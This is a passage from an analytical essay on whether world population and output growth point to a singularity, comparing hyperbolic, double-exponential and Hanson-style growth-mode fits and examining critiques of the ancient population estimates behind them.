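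Some of the scatter comes from using short periods, but a longer period would still have given a Roman in 1 CE the wrong date. Averaging growth from 1000 BCE to 1 CE gives a date around 1440. A European in the year 1000 who averaged over the previous thousand years would have got about 5270.

The later forecasts agree better mainly because there was less time left. An error of 30% in B·g shifts the predicted date by more than a thousand years in a forecast made four thousand years before the singularity, but by only about twenty years in one made in 1960. Both errors look equally small on a logarithmic scale, so the points can lie near a straight line even though the early ones alone do not give a useful date.

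The ancient Egyptian economist would have done worse without hindsight about B. In Roodman's series, growth fell from 0.072% a year in the fourth millennium BCE to 0.064% in the second, while output rose nearly eightfold between 4000 and 1000 BCE. A fit to those three thousand years would give a slightly negative B and no singularity. Including the much slower growth before 5000 BCE would make B positive again, so even the sign of B depends on how far back the economist's records went.

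Population fits have the same problem. Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, assumed B = 1, making the yearly increase a constant times the square of population. The constant had to be 2.4 times as large after 1600 as before. With the earlier constant, the equation fitted the estimates from 8000 BCE to 1600 to within 12% on average, which is respectable for such data. But applied to the roughly 265 million people alive in 1000, it puts the date about 1,800 years later, near 2800. Yakovenko's date of 3130, from data up to 1700, is a similar miss.

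Roodman refitted the model at each point using only earlier data, which is closer to what an observer at the time would have had to do. For the earliest observations, the estimation often failed to converge, and it became stable only around 1500.

The modern part of the claim is better supported. The LessWrong post *How Roodman’s GWP model translates to TAI timelines* (TAI stands for transformative AI) lists the singularity dates that Roodman's model gives when the data end in successive decades. With data up to 1940, the date is 2029. Adding the 1940s, when output grew by only 0.6% a year, delays it to 2045. Adding the postwar boom makes it earlier again, 2020 with data up to 1960 and 2010 with data up to 1970.

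All of those dates fall in the first half of the 21st century, as claimed. After 1970, though, each further decade of data moved the date later, to 2014, 2022, 2031 and then 2038, and data up to 2019 moved it to 2047. The fits to data up to 2010 and up to 2019 both put the singularity 28 years after the data end.

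## Curves that fit the same history and give different dates

The fits in the last section disagreed about the date even though nearly all used hyperbolas. Other kinds of curve also accelerate, and some fit the same history about as well. Depending on the curve, the predicted singularity moves by centuries or disappears.

### Acceleration without a singularity

On a hyperbola, the growth rate rises as a power of size. Suppose that it rises with the logarithm of size instead:

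dA/dt = k·A·log A

Here A is the size of the economy, in a unit small enough to keep the logarithm positive, and k is a positive constant. Dividing by A gives g = k·log A. But g is also the speed at which log A rises, so log A grows exponentially at the rate k, and A itself grows as

A = A₀^(e^(kt))

This is double-exponential growth. The growth rate doubles every 0.69/k years for ever, yet A is finite on every date, because e^(kt) is.

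Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology behaves in this way. Stripped to its core, with P for population and T for technology, it looks like this:

d(log P)/dt = a·log T
d(log T)/dt = b·log P

In this model, as in Kremer's, more people speed up invention and better technology speeds up population growth. But doubling the population adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate of technology, whereas in Kremer's model it doubles that rate. After a while, the logarithms of population P and technology T both grow exponentially at the rate √(ab), so P and T grow double-exponentially.

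The invented superexponential economy from the first section, which has B = 0.5 and a singularity in year 200, shows how hard it is to tell such curves apart. An economist in year 150 fits three curves to records of the economy's size: the true hyperbola, a double exponential with k = 0.96% a year, and the sum of two ordinary exponentials, one for a large sector growing at 1.0% a year and one for a tiny sector growing at 4.4%.

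| Year | Hyperbola | Double exponential | Two exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 178 | 170 | 178 |
| 100 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 150 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 175 | 6,400 | 4,300 | 4,000 |
| 190 | 40,000 | 8,800 | 7,300 |
| 200 | infinite | 15,000 | 11,000 |
| 250 | none | 570,000 | 93,000 |

Up to year 150 the economy grows sixteenfold, and the other two curves stay within 5% of the hyperbola. That is less than the scatter of about 7% in the population estimates behind the 1960 forecast. After year 150 the three curves diverge quickly. Growth passes 30% a year in year 193 on the hyperbola and in year 373 on the double exponential. With two exponentials it never reaches 30%, because it levels off at 4.4%.

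Accurate yearly figures would help a little. In year 150 the hyperbola is growing at 4.0% and the other two curves at 3.5% and 3.4%, so a few decades of careful measurement might rule the hyperbola in or out. Telling the other two apart would take much longer.

Anyone who treats the double exponential as a hyperbola will also predict a singularity that keeps receding. On this curve a 1% rise in size raises the growth rate by k/g percent, so the growth exponent B equals k/g and falls as growth speeds up, instead of staying constant. Substituting k/g for B in 1/(B·g), the formula for the time left, always gives 1/k, here 104 years. The predicted singularity is 104 years away in year 0 and still 104 years away in year 300. The dates from Roodman's model receded in much the same way during the 2010s, though an economy that had stopped accelerating could produce the same pattern.

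### What decides whether a curve reaches infinity

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) works out the general condition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He studies AI systems that help to build their successors, but the mathematics applies to anything whose growth depends on its size.

Write dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. Climbing by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all these times from the present size A₀ to infinity gives

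t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, the curve has a singularity t* years from now. For the hyperbola, f(A) = s·A^(1+B), and the integral is A₀^(−B)/(s·B), the same expression as in the first section. For f(A) = k·A·log A, the integral grows like log(log A), very slowly but without limit, so there is no singularity. For f(A) = A·(log A)², the integral is finite, so there is a singularity.

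The integral runs over every size up to infinity, but history covers only the sizes the economy has already reached. Two functions can agree on the whole of the past and differ beyond it, so that the integral is finite for one and infinite for the other. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the quantity grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every time t, although many economists would call the growth hyperbolic. Ord counts rising returns as some evidence for an explosion, but thinks nobody can confirm one or rule it out from measurements over a limited range without strong assumptions about the form of f.

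Ord also objects that these equations treat feedback as continuous. Real feedback happens in steps, because someone has to build a better machine before it can help design the next one. If each step takes a fixed time, growth cannot become infinite by a finite date, however large the improvement per step. The rule f(A) = A² gives a hyperbola in continuous time but only a double exponential in fixed steps. To reach a singularity, the steps must shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. In a toy model by Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double computer speeds in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, completing infinitely many doublings in four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that any real process could keep shortening its steps in this way.

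In Kremer's loop, extra output leads to extra births, but a baby needs fifteen or twenty years to become an inventor. This delay hardly mattered while population took centuries to double, so a smooth hyperbola could describe the past well. By 1963 population was doubling about every 30 years, not much longer than one round of the loop, so the hyperbola would soon have stopped fitting even if birth rates had stayed high.

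The choice of curve affects the date of very fast growth as well as the date of a singularity. In the example above, it moves the date of very fast growth by 180 years. This matters because growth could become alarming well short of a singularity, as Ord points out.

### Hanson's growth modes

The sum of two exponentials is a miniature of a model by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised until the end of 2000, described two million years of world output with a handful of ordinary exponentials, which he called growth modes. Growth within a mode is steady. The economy speeds up only when a small, faster-growing sector becomes large enough to dominate the old one. (Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* leans towards a similar picture of separate transitions.)

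Hanson's series has 54 points. He took De Long's output estimates and replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones. A plain sum of exponentials needed four terms to fit well, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, corresponded to no recognisable way of life. It was there to smooth the passage from farming to industry. Hanson preferred to use three terms and to combine them, two at a time, with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

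output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. When a is large, the economy switches abruptly from the slow mode x to the fast mode y, and when a is close to zero, it shifts gradually. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for the same land, and a = 0.094 for industry, which grew alongside farming and helped it. The fit gave the following modes.

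| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | about 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145-fold | over 9.2 |

(The speed-up for foraging is relative to the growth of animal brains, which doubled in maximum size about every 34 million years. Industry "began to dominate" only in 2020 because the fitted transition is so gradual.)

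In this equation, growth approaches the industrial rate and stays there, so it does not produce another takeoff. To get a date, Hanson had to assume that the next growth mode will resemble earlier ones in how much faster it is than the mode before it and in how many times output doubles before it arrives.

To estimate how fast the world economy would grow next, he divided the industrial doubling time by each of the past speed-ups. With the CES model, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. With the plain sum, which fits the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%), the estimated doubling time ranges from under three weeks to four years. The plain sum splits the change from farming to industry into two smaller jumps of about 15-fold and 4-fold, so the pattern of jumps of a hundredfold or more depends on the formula used to join the modes.

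Hanson's dates for the next transition span about two centuries, though they all come from one data set. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as an earlier mode did, the simple sum of exponentials puts the transition in 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on the earlier mode used, or in 2162 if that mode is brain growth. The CES model gives 1976, 1996 or 2072. When Hanson counted the doublings slightly differently, he got 2067, 2075 and 2120.

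Hanson's other forecasts widen the range of dates. In June 1998, when he announced an early version of the paper in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a faster mode "within the next 50 years or so". In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he used a separate model of the supply and demand for investment and estimated about a century and a half. In May 2000 he found it hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely within a century. In the final version of the paper, that December, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change might come.

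### How much two or three transitions can tell us

"Weakly" seems right. If the number of doublings in each mode is an independent draw from the same unknown distribution, the number after two completed modes has a one in three chance each of falling below both, between them or above both. In the CES model, industry has already doubled more times than either foraging or farming, so those two modes no longer put an upper limit on the date. The later dates come from the growth of animal brains, which has no obvious connection with output, or from counting differently.

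Even the two completed modes are uncertain. Hanson's foraging mode depends on two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE: ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. He used anthropologists' reading of the genetic evidence, but they reported only that they could not reject steady exponential growth.

We can also test the method on the one transition it might have predicted, the end of the farming era. An economist who knew only that output had doubled 8.9 times under foraging would have expected farming to last 8.9 doublings too. It lasted 7.6. At 909 years per doubling, that error of 1.3 doublings makes the forecast about 1,200 years late.

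Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the twentieth century. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it actually grew 37-fold. The CES model predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the arrival of industry at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed. Hanson concluded that the model's estimates of timing were less reliable than its estimates of growth rates.

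The predicted growth rates have also been too high since 2000. The plain sum's 15-year doubling time means growth of about 4.7% a year. The CES model implies about 5.5% in 2020, halfway between the farming and industrial rates, and more each year after that. World output grew by 3.5% a year in the 2010s. The predicted transition dates of 1963, 1976 and 1996 passed without a new growth mode, and those from 2032 onward can't be checked yet.

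Slower growth also makes the remaining dates later, because Hanson counts doublings rather than years. In his 2004 essay *Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he expected a new growth mode within about seven more doublings, "i.e., the next seventy years", which assumes a doubling every ten years. At 3.5% annual growth, a doubling takes twenty years, so seven would take until about 2144.

By 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson was describing the transition as perhaps already overdue, or else due by around 2075. A forecast this loose is hard to refute. On his blog, in *Testing My Growth Model*, he said the model would be tested "within a century or so", and a reader objected that a jump in 2130 would make him right after most people who remembered the forecast had died. Hanson also proposed testing the model against prehistory. It implies that growth sped up smoothly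 between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, with no sudden creative explosion around 50,000 years ago, and he cited archaeologists who were finding such gradual change. If they are right, that supports his account of how modes replace each other, but it doesn't help date the next one.

### Dates from lists of milestones

Some futurists count turning points instead of measuring population or output. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the time between successive major milestones, from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet. The gaps shrink steadily, and he expected a technological singularity around 2045.

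Kurzweil called the pattern exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned each gap upside down, so that a gap of 100 years became a rate of 0.01 milestones a year, and found that a hyperbola fitted the rates far better:

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Both descriptions are partly right. The pace of change rises exponentially with the number of milestones passed, but hyperbolically with time, because the milestones arrive faster and faster.

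Korotayev then repeated the exercise with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov and got 2027. The coincidence impressed him because Panov and Theodore Modis, the physicist who had compiled Kurzweil's list, worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources. Modis had 27 milestones and Panov 20, and only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both lists.

A constant of about 2 means that the gap after each milestone is roughly half of the time left. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, used the same pattern to get an end point of about 2040. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2006), he placed history's main chapters 512 human lifetimes before the end point, then 256, then 128 and so on, counting a lifetime as 80 years. Agriculture falls at 128 lifetimes and the decades after the Second World War at one.

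The milestones in these lists span billions of years, but only the last few affect the predicted date of the singularity. The earlier ones support the halving pattern. Moving the singularity from 2029 to 2045 lengthens the wait from the invention of agriculture by about 0.15%, too little to show up in any list, but it lengthens the wait from 1950 by 20%. Panov's final rate, for example, uses the 41 years between the information revolution of 1950 and the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. If he had used a later event instead of 1991, his date would have been later too.

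Modis became one of the sharpest critics of this use of his list. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he wrote that he had compiled it from fifteen timelines, only twelve of them independent. One had reached him without dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some entries came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class. He then reduced 302 events to 28 clusters, from which Kurzweil dropped the Big Bang.

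Modis also showed that the same data points allow opposite forecasts. An exponential curve fitted to the amount of change per milestone put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022. An S-shaped curve fitted slightly better and put them in 2033, 2078 and 2146. In 2012, Modis saw no obvious candidate for the 2009 milestone and favoured the S-curve.

S-curves are no more reliable for long-range forecasts, as his own chapter shows. His S-curve for world population since 1900 levels off this century at under 10 billion people, while his curve for population since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion around the year 2700.

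Modis's more serious worry was that the acceleration might not exist. People remember recent events better, and a historian who looks further back finds fewer that stand out. An acquaintance, for example, had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. Schmidhuber raised the same possibility. He suggested that individuals and history books may give equal space to periods that get longer the further back they lie, which would make events seem to converge on the present in any century. He added that he was born in 1963, wanted to see the singularity, and might be finding patterns to suit himself.

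This makes the agreement between Modis and Panov weaker evidence. Using different sources keeps them from copying each other's mistakes, but both sets of sources could still share a bias in which events people remember. It also isn't clear what would count against their dates. Korotayev's equation implies further milestones in about 2012, 2020 and 2024, and someone looking for a suitable event could find one for each.

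In 2018, and again in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025), Korotayev interpreted the date as a turning point after which the pace of change will begin to slow, rather than as the start of an explosion. Kurzweil used much the same data but expected change to keep accelerating.

### Do simplicity and theory favour the hyperbola?

People who take the hyperbola seriously can reply that a list of possible curves proves little, because someone can always invent a function that fits the past and then does something odd. They can argue that a simple curve deserves more trust when it fits thousands of years of data and there is a reason to expect growth to follow it.

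Simplicity favors the hyperbola, which has three adjustable constants, over Hanson's versions, which have eight each. But the best hyperbola for Hanson's series had an average error of 10%, more than five times that of his modes, and reached infinity in 2004. Under the usual statistical penalties, so large an improvement over 54 points would easily justify five extra constants if the errors were independent. Hanson found swings around his curve that lasted 500 to 1,500 years, however, so the errors aren't independent and his advantage is smaller than it looks. Simplicity also gives no reason to prefer the hyperbola to the double exponential, which has three constants too.

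The argument from theory is better. Davidson traces accelerating growth to increasing returns. If doubling all the inputs that people can accumulate more than doubles output, growth feeds on itself. This is a good reason to expect acceleration while the feedback holds, but it doesn't show that the growth rate must rise as a power of size. Economists generally use power functions because they are convenient, and in Ord's view the conclusions depend mostly on that assumption.

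One argument for using powers of A instead of A·log A is that double exponential growth occupies a very narrow range between exponential growth and growth with a singularity. Replacing A·log A with A to the power 1.001 produces a singularity, though possibly a remote one. Ord concedes that small changes, such as ideas becoming slightly harder to find, could easily push a process out of this range. But he also describes a plausible way to get double exponential growth: total output scales with the number of researchers, and each becomes a little more productive by learning from the others, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Kurzweil, despite his association with the word "singularity", preferred the double exponential equation because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. Double exponential growth also stops being a special case once the feedback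 takes time, and Ord expects it unless the delay can shrink towards zero.

Davidson also describes a view for people who trust none of these models. Growth has sped up a great deal over history and nobody fully understands why, so it would be rash to rule out another large increase. That seems reasonable and avoids choosing a curve, but it gives a probability of faster growth without a date.

The simplest curve is a straight line, which doesn't accelerate. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Philippon found that productivity, meaning output for given amounts of labour and capital, rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), which he wrote with Callum Jones and David López-Salido, compares the two forms by Bayesian methods and reports that the evidence favoured the additive form even when they initially assumed it was unlikely. Productivity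 is only one ingredient of output, so this doesn't refute a hyperbola fitted to world output. For the distant past, Philippon's model consists of straight lines joined at breaks where the yearly amount changes. Between breaks the percentage growth rate slowly falls, and the line can't be used to predict the next break.

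## How well the record shows that growth accelerated

The hyperbola, Hanson's growth modes and Philippon's joined lines give different dates for the next takeoff, or none, but in all three, growth is far faster now than in the distant past, and most critics of the dates accept this. The evidence is a few dozen estimates of ancient population, and the best-known test of it is in Kremer's 1993 paper.

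### Growth against population over a million years

In Kremer's theory, more people means more inventors, so a graph of the population growth rate against population size should be a straight line rising from zero. If technology instead improves at a pace that doesn't depend on population size, the line should be flat.

Kremer divided the time from one million BCE to 1990 into 37 periods and compared the population at the start of each with its average growth rate until the next. In the fitted line, predicted yearly growth is almost exactly zero at zero population and rises by 0.52 percentage points for every extra billion people, with a standard error of 0.03. Population size accounts for 92% of the variation in growth. When Kremer instead modeled growth as a power of population, he estimated the growth exponent B at between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether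 he included the 1970s and 1980s. He advised treating these values with caution because a wide range of exponents fitted about equally well.

Most of the slope comes from modern times. Growth ran between 0.4% and 2% a year in the twelve periods since 1750, and never exceeded 0.33% in any earlier period. Kremer therefore tried several checks. When he gave long periods more weight, the slope stayed at 0.50, though the share of variation explained fell to 62%. He also ran the unweighted test on data ending at successive dates. Population was a significant predictor from 4000 BCE until Rome began to decline, and again in 1000 and 1100, but the Mongol conquests and the Black Death then hid the relationship until about 1500.

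His simplest evidence for an early acceleration is a set of long-run averages, which smooth out such disasters. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, and by 0.073% a year from 1 to 1600 CE.

Random errors in the figures should have made the relationship harder to find. If the population estimate for the year 1000 is too low, growth over the next century looks too fast. A small population then appears to go with rapid growth, the opposite of what Kremer predicted. He worried more that the people who compiled the figures might have had a theory of population growth in mind.

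### Five regions and a rising sea

Kremer's other test compares places instead of periods. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If their inhabitants started with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more people and, by Kremer's theory, should have invented more by the time Columbus restored contact.

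In 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World was the most advanced, and the Americas had farming and cities. Australians were hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians had neither, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the chance of getting this order would be 1 in 120.

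Kremer also calculated how dense each population should have become if it had followed its own hyperbola with B = 1 for 11,500 years.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | not calculated |

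Kremer chose the equation's constant to match the Old World's density, so only the other regions test the theory. The equation gives about the right densities for Australia and Tasmania, but less than a sixth of the estimated density for the Americas. The constant also has to be more than six times the slope from the time series. Kremer suggests that the starting population may be too low and that sub-Saharan Africa should perhaps count as a separate region. With both changes, the calculated figure for the Americas rises to 0.2.

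The comparison is good evidence that size helped long before industry, and it relies on far fewer ancient population figures than the regression. But a larger landmass may have other advantages, such as more plants and animals to domesticate. And a ranking of five regions can't show whether growth within the Old World accelerated steadily or in jumps.

### How the early figures are made

Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases, and Richard Jones. For dates from 200 BCE onward, McEvedy and Jones added up regional estimates, the best of which are based on Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier dates they had only archaeology and anthropology.

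Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones filled the gaps in their population atlas. They often started from a country's first census and worked backwards, apparently choosing a round growth percentage for each interval. In 35% of the countries with figures for both dates, the estimated population exactly doubles between the year 1 and 1000. Where records were missing, they based a country's figures on a neighbour's. They give Afghanistan half of Iran's population in every year before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda identical populations until 1800. The atlas gives figures for Burma back to 400 BCE, but their evidence was a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871.

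Population estimates have large errors even for England, one of the best-documented countries. In the atlas, the population of England and Wales grows by 0.32%, 0.26% and 0.10% a year over the three half-centuries from 1600. The historians Tony Wrigley and Roger Schofield later reconstructed births and deaths and got 0.5%, −0.07% and 0.26% for the same periods.

The population estimate for the year 1 shows how an assumption can create a pattern. The demographer John Durand gave ranges whose midpoints are 300 million people in the year 1 and 310 million in 1000, which implies almost no growth. McEvedy and Jones put the population in the year 1 about 100 million below that in 1000. Guinnane reports that they defended this by saying it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone agreed described population growth. Kremer's series includes their figures, 170 million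 and 265 million.

The table shows what difference this makes to average yearly growth. (Durand's series starts in the year 1, so both rows use the atlas's four million people for 10,000 BCE.)

| Source | 10,000 BCE to 1 | 1 to 1000 | 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 0.037% | 0.044% | 0.061% |
| Durand | 0.043% | 0.003% | 0.035% |

In the atlas's figures, growth is faster after the year 1 than before it. In Durand's, growth nearly stops for a millennium, and its average over the fifteen centuries to 1500 is lower than over the ten thousand years before. Average growth would have been the same before and after the year 1 if the population that year was about 230 million. The economist Colin Clark's estimate of 256 million, for the year 14, is above that figure and so implies that growth slowed, as Durand's does, while Deevey's 133 million implies that it accelerated.

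The evidence that growth accelerated between the first farms and 1500 depends heavily on a number that McEvedy and Jones chose partly because it made the curve smoother. Kremer points out that a bias towards exponential curves should count against his theory, since the theory predicts a steeper one. That is true in general, but here the bias removed a thousand years of near-stagnation that would have fitted neither curve well.

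Kremer repeated his regression with population figures from Durand, Deevey and Clark, and larger populations grew faster in all three series. But Durand's series has only five growth rates, three of them after 1500, so it is mostly evidence of the modern surge in growth.

Output figures don't provide an independent check. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the very long run, De Long's and Maddison's. Maddison drew heavily on the atlas for dates before 1500, and an error in Kremer's population growth figures affects De Long's output figures twice, through population and through income. De Long noted that the published population series mostly agree, but that their agreement does not make them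 correct.

None of this casts doubt on the modern acceleration. Between 1750 and 1800, world population grew by about 0.45% a year. If it had grown that fast from the year 1 to 1500, the world would have had only about half a million people in the year 1, but Kremer estimates that China alone had 53 million.

### Garfinkel's review

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel asked whether the economic growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy ever since the Neolithic, as Kremer's theory implies, or had jumped only around the Industrial Revolution. He concluded that growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend.

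As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also tested the figures as they stand by fitting the equation g = s·y^B to population from 10,000 BCE onward, adding one data point at a time. B was not significantly above zero until he included data up to about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

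When Garfinkel gave longer periods more weight, as Kremer had, B was significantly above zero for most of the record. That result came mainly from one period, 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when population supposedly rose from four to five million. Without that period, B was again not significantly different from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

The earliest population figures are among the least certain. Kremer mentions estimates of ten million for 10,000 BCE, which would mean that population fell over the next five thousand years instead of rising slowly. De Long cites Blaxter, whose figure for about 5000 BCE is eight times everyone else's. If Blaxter's figure and Kremer's own figure for 10,000 BCE are both right, population grew about ten times as fast over that period as Kremer's series shows.

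Adding modern data makes B positive, but Garfinkel thinks this is little evidence about earlier growth. If population had not grown at all before 1700 and had grown by a steady 2% a year ever since, the same regression would also give a positive B.

Garfinkel then looked for evidence that did not depend on the atlas. Archaeologists can estimate population by counting how many remains, such as charcoal and bones, date from each period, after allowing for the greater loss of older remains. In many regions these counts rise suddenly, often when the researchers think intensive farming began, and then level off or fall. Over the few thousand years around such a rise, population often grew as fast as it is usually estimated to have grown between the years 1 and 1500. Garfinkel read this off published graphs without doing his own statistics, and he gave about a one in three chance that the counts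 are useless for this question.

Garfinkel also tried genetic data, with less success. Geneticists estimate effective population size, a measure of genetic diversity that can fall while the number of people rises, for example when one tribe wipes out another and takes its land. After a commenter pointed this out, Garfinkel agreed that the genetic estimates probably can't show how total population grew.

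Other archaeological work fits poorly with a single smooth curve. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that early farmers in Europe grew in number at the same rate as foragers in North America at the time. This is also a problem for Hanson's modes, in which growth is much faster under farming than under foraging. *A model of long-term population growth* summarizes three decades of research as showing long stretches of roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, separated by recessions and sometimes by centuries or millennia of stagnation.

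### Steady acceleration or a phase transition

In a later comment, Garfinkel set out two explanations of the Industrial Revolution. In the first, which he calls "stable dynamics", Kremer's feedback between population and ideas operated, though unevenly, from the Neolithic to the twentieth century. In the second, which he calls a "phase transition", the growth process changed within a few centuries because some barrier fell or a new feedback began. He leans towards the second, for reasons that mostly don't depend on population figures.

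One reason is that it happened in Britain, which produced an extremely large share of the key inventions. China was about as advanced and had roughly thirty times as many people, but most historians see little technological progress there in the same period. If scale drives invention, a small island is an odd place for the breakthrough. Kremer would answer that ideas spread, so a country can use inventions from everywhere. That explains why Belgium, his own example, is rich, but not why so many of the inventions were British.

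Barriers other than scale can also hold growth back for a long time. For much of its history South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea, and population doesn't explain the difference. Before industry, every country faced limits of this kind. Nearly all energy came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, so output depended on the supply of fertile land. Much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops and newly cleared land, and less of it from better machines. Coal removed the limit on energy only in the nineteenth century, too late to explain the faster growth of 1500 to 1800.

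Earlier surges also faded. In Kremer's regional figures, China's population grew by about three quarters between 1000 and 1200, but it had lost most of that gain to the Mongol conquests by 1300. In the same figures, Europe's population grew by just under half between 1500 and 1700. An economist who saw only the first two centuries of each surge would have had no obvious reason to predict that Europe's would be the one to last.

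The two explanations can overlap. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* argues that population and technology reinforced each other in repeated waves over roughly the last ten thousand years, and that industrial growth was another such wave, driven by fossil fuels. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, pointed out in the discussion of Garfinkel's review that a great improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming. Invention could therefore have been accelerating for centuries before the effect was visible in total output.

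### What the replies change

The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted Garfinkel's main point about the data, that a 50% error in the population estimate for the year 1 could erase the apparent acceleration between then and 1500. But he thought this removed only one piece of evidence for steady acceleration and did not support a jump. There was still evidence that growth had accelerated over much longer periods, and also since 1500, where the figures are better.

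Christiano also preferred a single curve for its simplicity. The archaeological spurts didn't persuade him, because they came at different times in different regions and researchers linked them to different causes. He had simulated continuous growth with random shocks and found that it often looked like two curves joined. He also argued that if energy, literacy, trade and law all mattered, a jump would require them to change at about the same time. Garfinkel replied that historians think they did change at about the same time, although he found the reason somewhat mysterious.

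Roodman raised a more technical problem. When a researcher models population as a curve plus errors, which are whatever the curve misses, every curve fits if the errors can take any form. To compare curves, the researcher has to state how the errors arise, for instance that each is independent of the one before. The researcher can then detect a wrong curve because its errors don't match that description. For example, if an S-curve levels off in 1950 while the real population keeps rising, all the later errors have the same sign.

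By this standard Roodman considered Kremer's test better than most. Kremer had checked whether his errors were independent, while Garfinkel's imaginary population with no growth before 1700 was not put through the same check. But Kremer's checks gave mixed results. A test for a break in 1800 found none in the full record but could find one when Kremer left out the data after 1960. Roodman also thought Kremer's model was flawed because it leaves out how a shock in one decade affects growth in the next, and he built a random model to correct this.

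His other objection was that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value of B. The data before 1700 count against Kremer's B = 1, but growth accelerates at any B above zero. Garfinkel called both criticisms valid. He had started with B = 1, then realized that whether B was above zero was the more important question, but only partly rewrote the review.

Garfinkel's interval for B, −0.2 to 0.5, is wide enough to include both steady growth and substantial acceleration. Population rose about a hundredfold between 10,000 BCE and 1500. If B were 0.5, the growth rate should have risen about tenfold over that time, and if B were zero, it should not have risen at all. The test is therefore evidence against Kremer's exact law, but it doesn't show that growth before industry was steady.

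Roodman himself was open to jumps in growth. When he fitted his model to output up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was, which is mild evidence that something had changed. AI Impacts, a research group, got a different impression in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020). When it plotted doubling times against world output, the Industrial Revolution fell almost exactly on the trend, though the group called its analysis very crude and said it had no considered view.

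Even a close fit would not settle the matter. *Footprints to singularity* fits world population since the year 1000 with a smooth curve whose growth rate rises exponentially. The curve is within 17% of every figure except one recent one. According to the paper, a hyperbola also fits, and it is rejected only because it lacks a physical explanation. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska use a longer record and find several changes of pattern, including one around the fall of Rome.

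### Why a stable law matters for the date

Growth is much faster now than before 1500, and nobody in this exchange denies it. Whether a single law produced the rise remains open, and a forecast depends far more on that than on the rise itself. For example, a hypothetical population could have grown by 0.05% a year until it reached 500 million and by 1% a year since then, reaching two billion today. Its growth rate would have jumped once and not changed since. Fitting g = s·y^B, where g is the growth rate and y is the population, to those two sizes and growth rates would give B = 2.2 and, from 1/(B·g), a singularity 46 years away. That date would come entirely from treating one jump as part of a continuing law.

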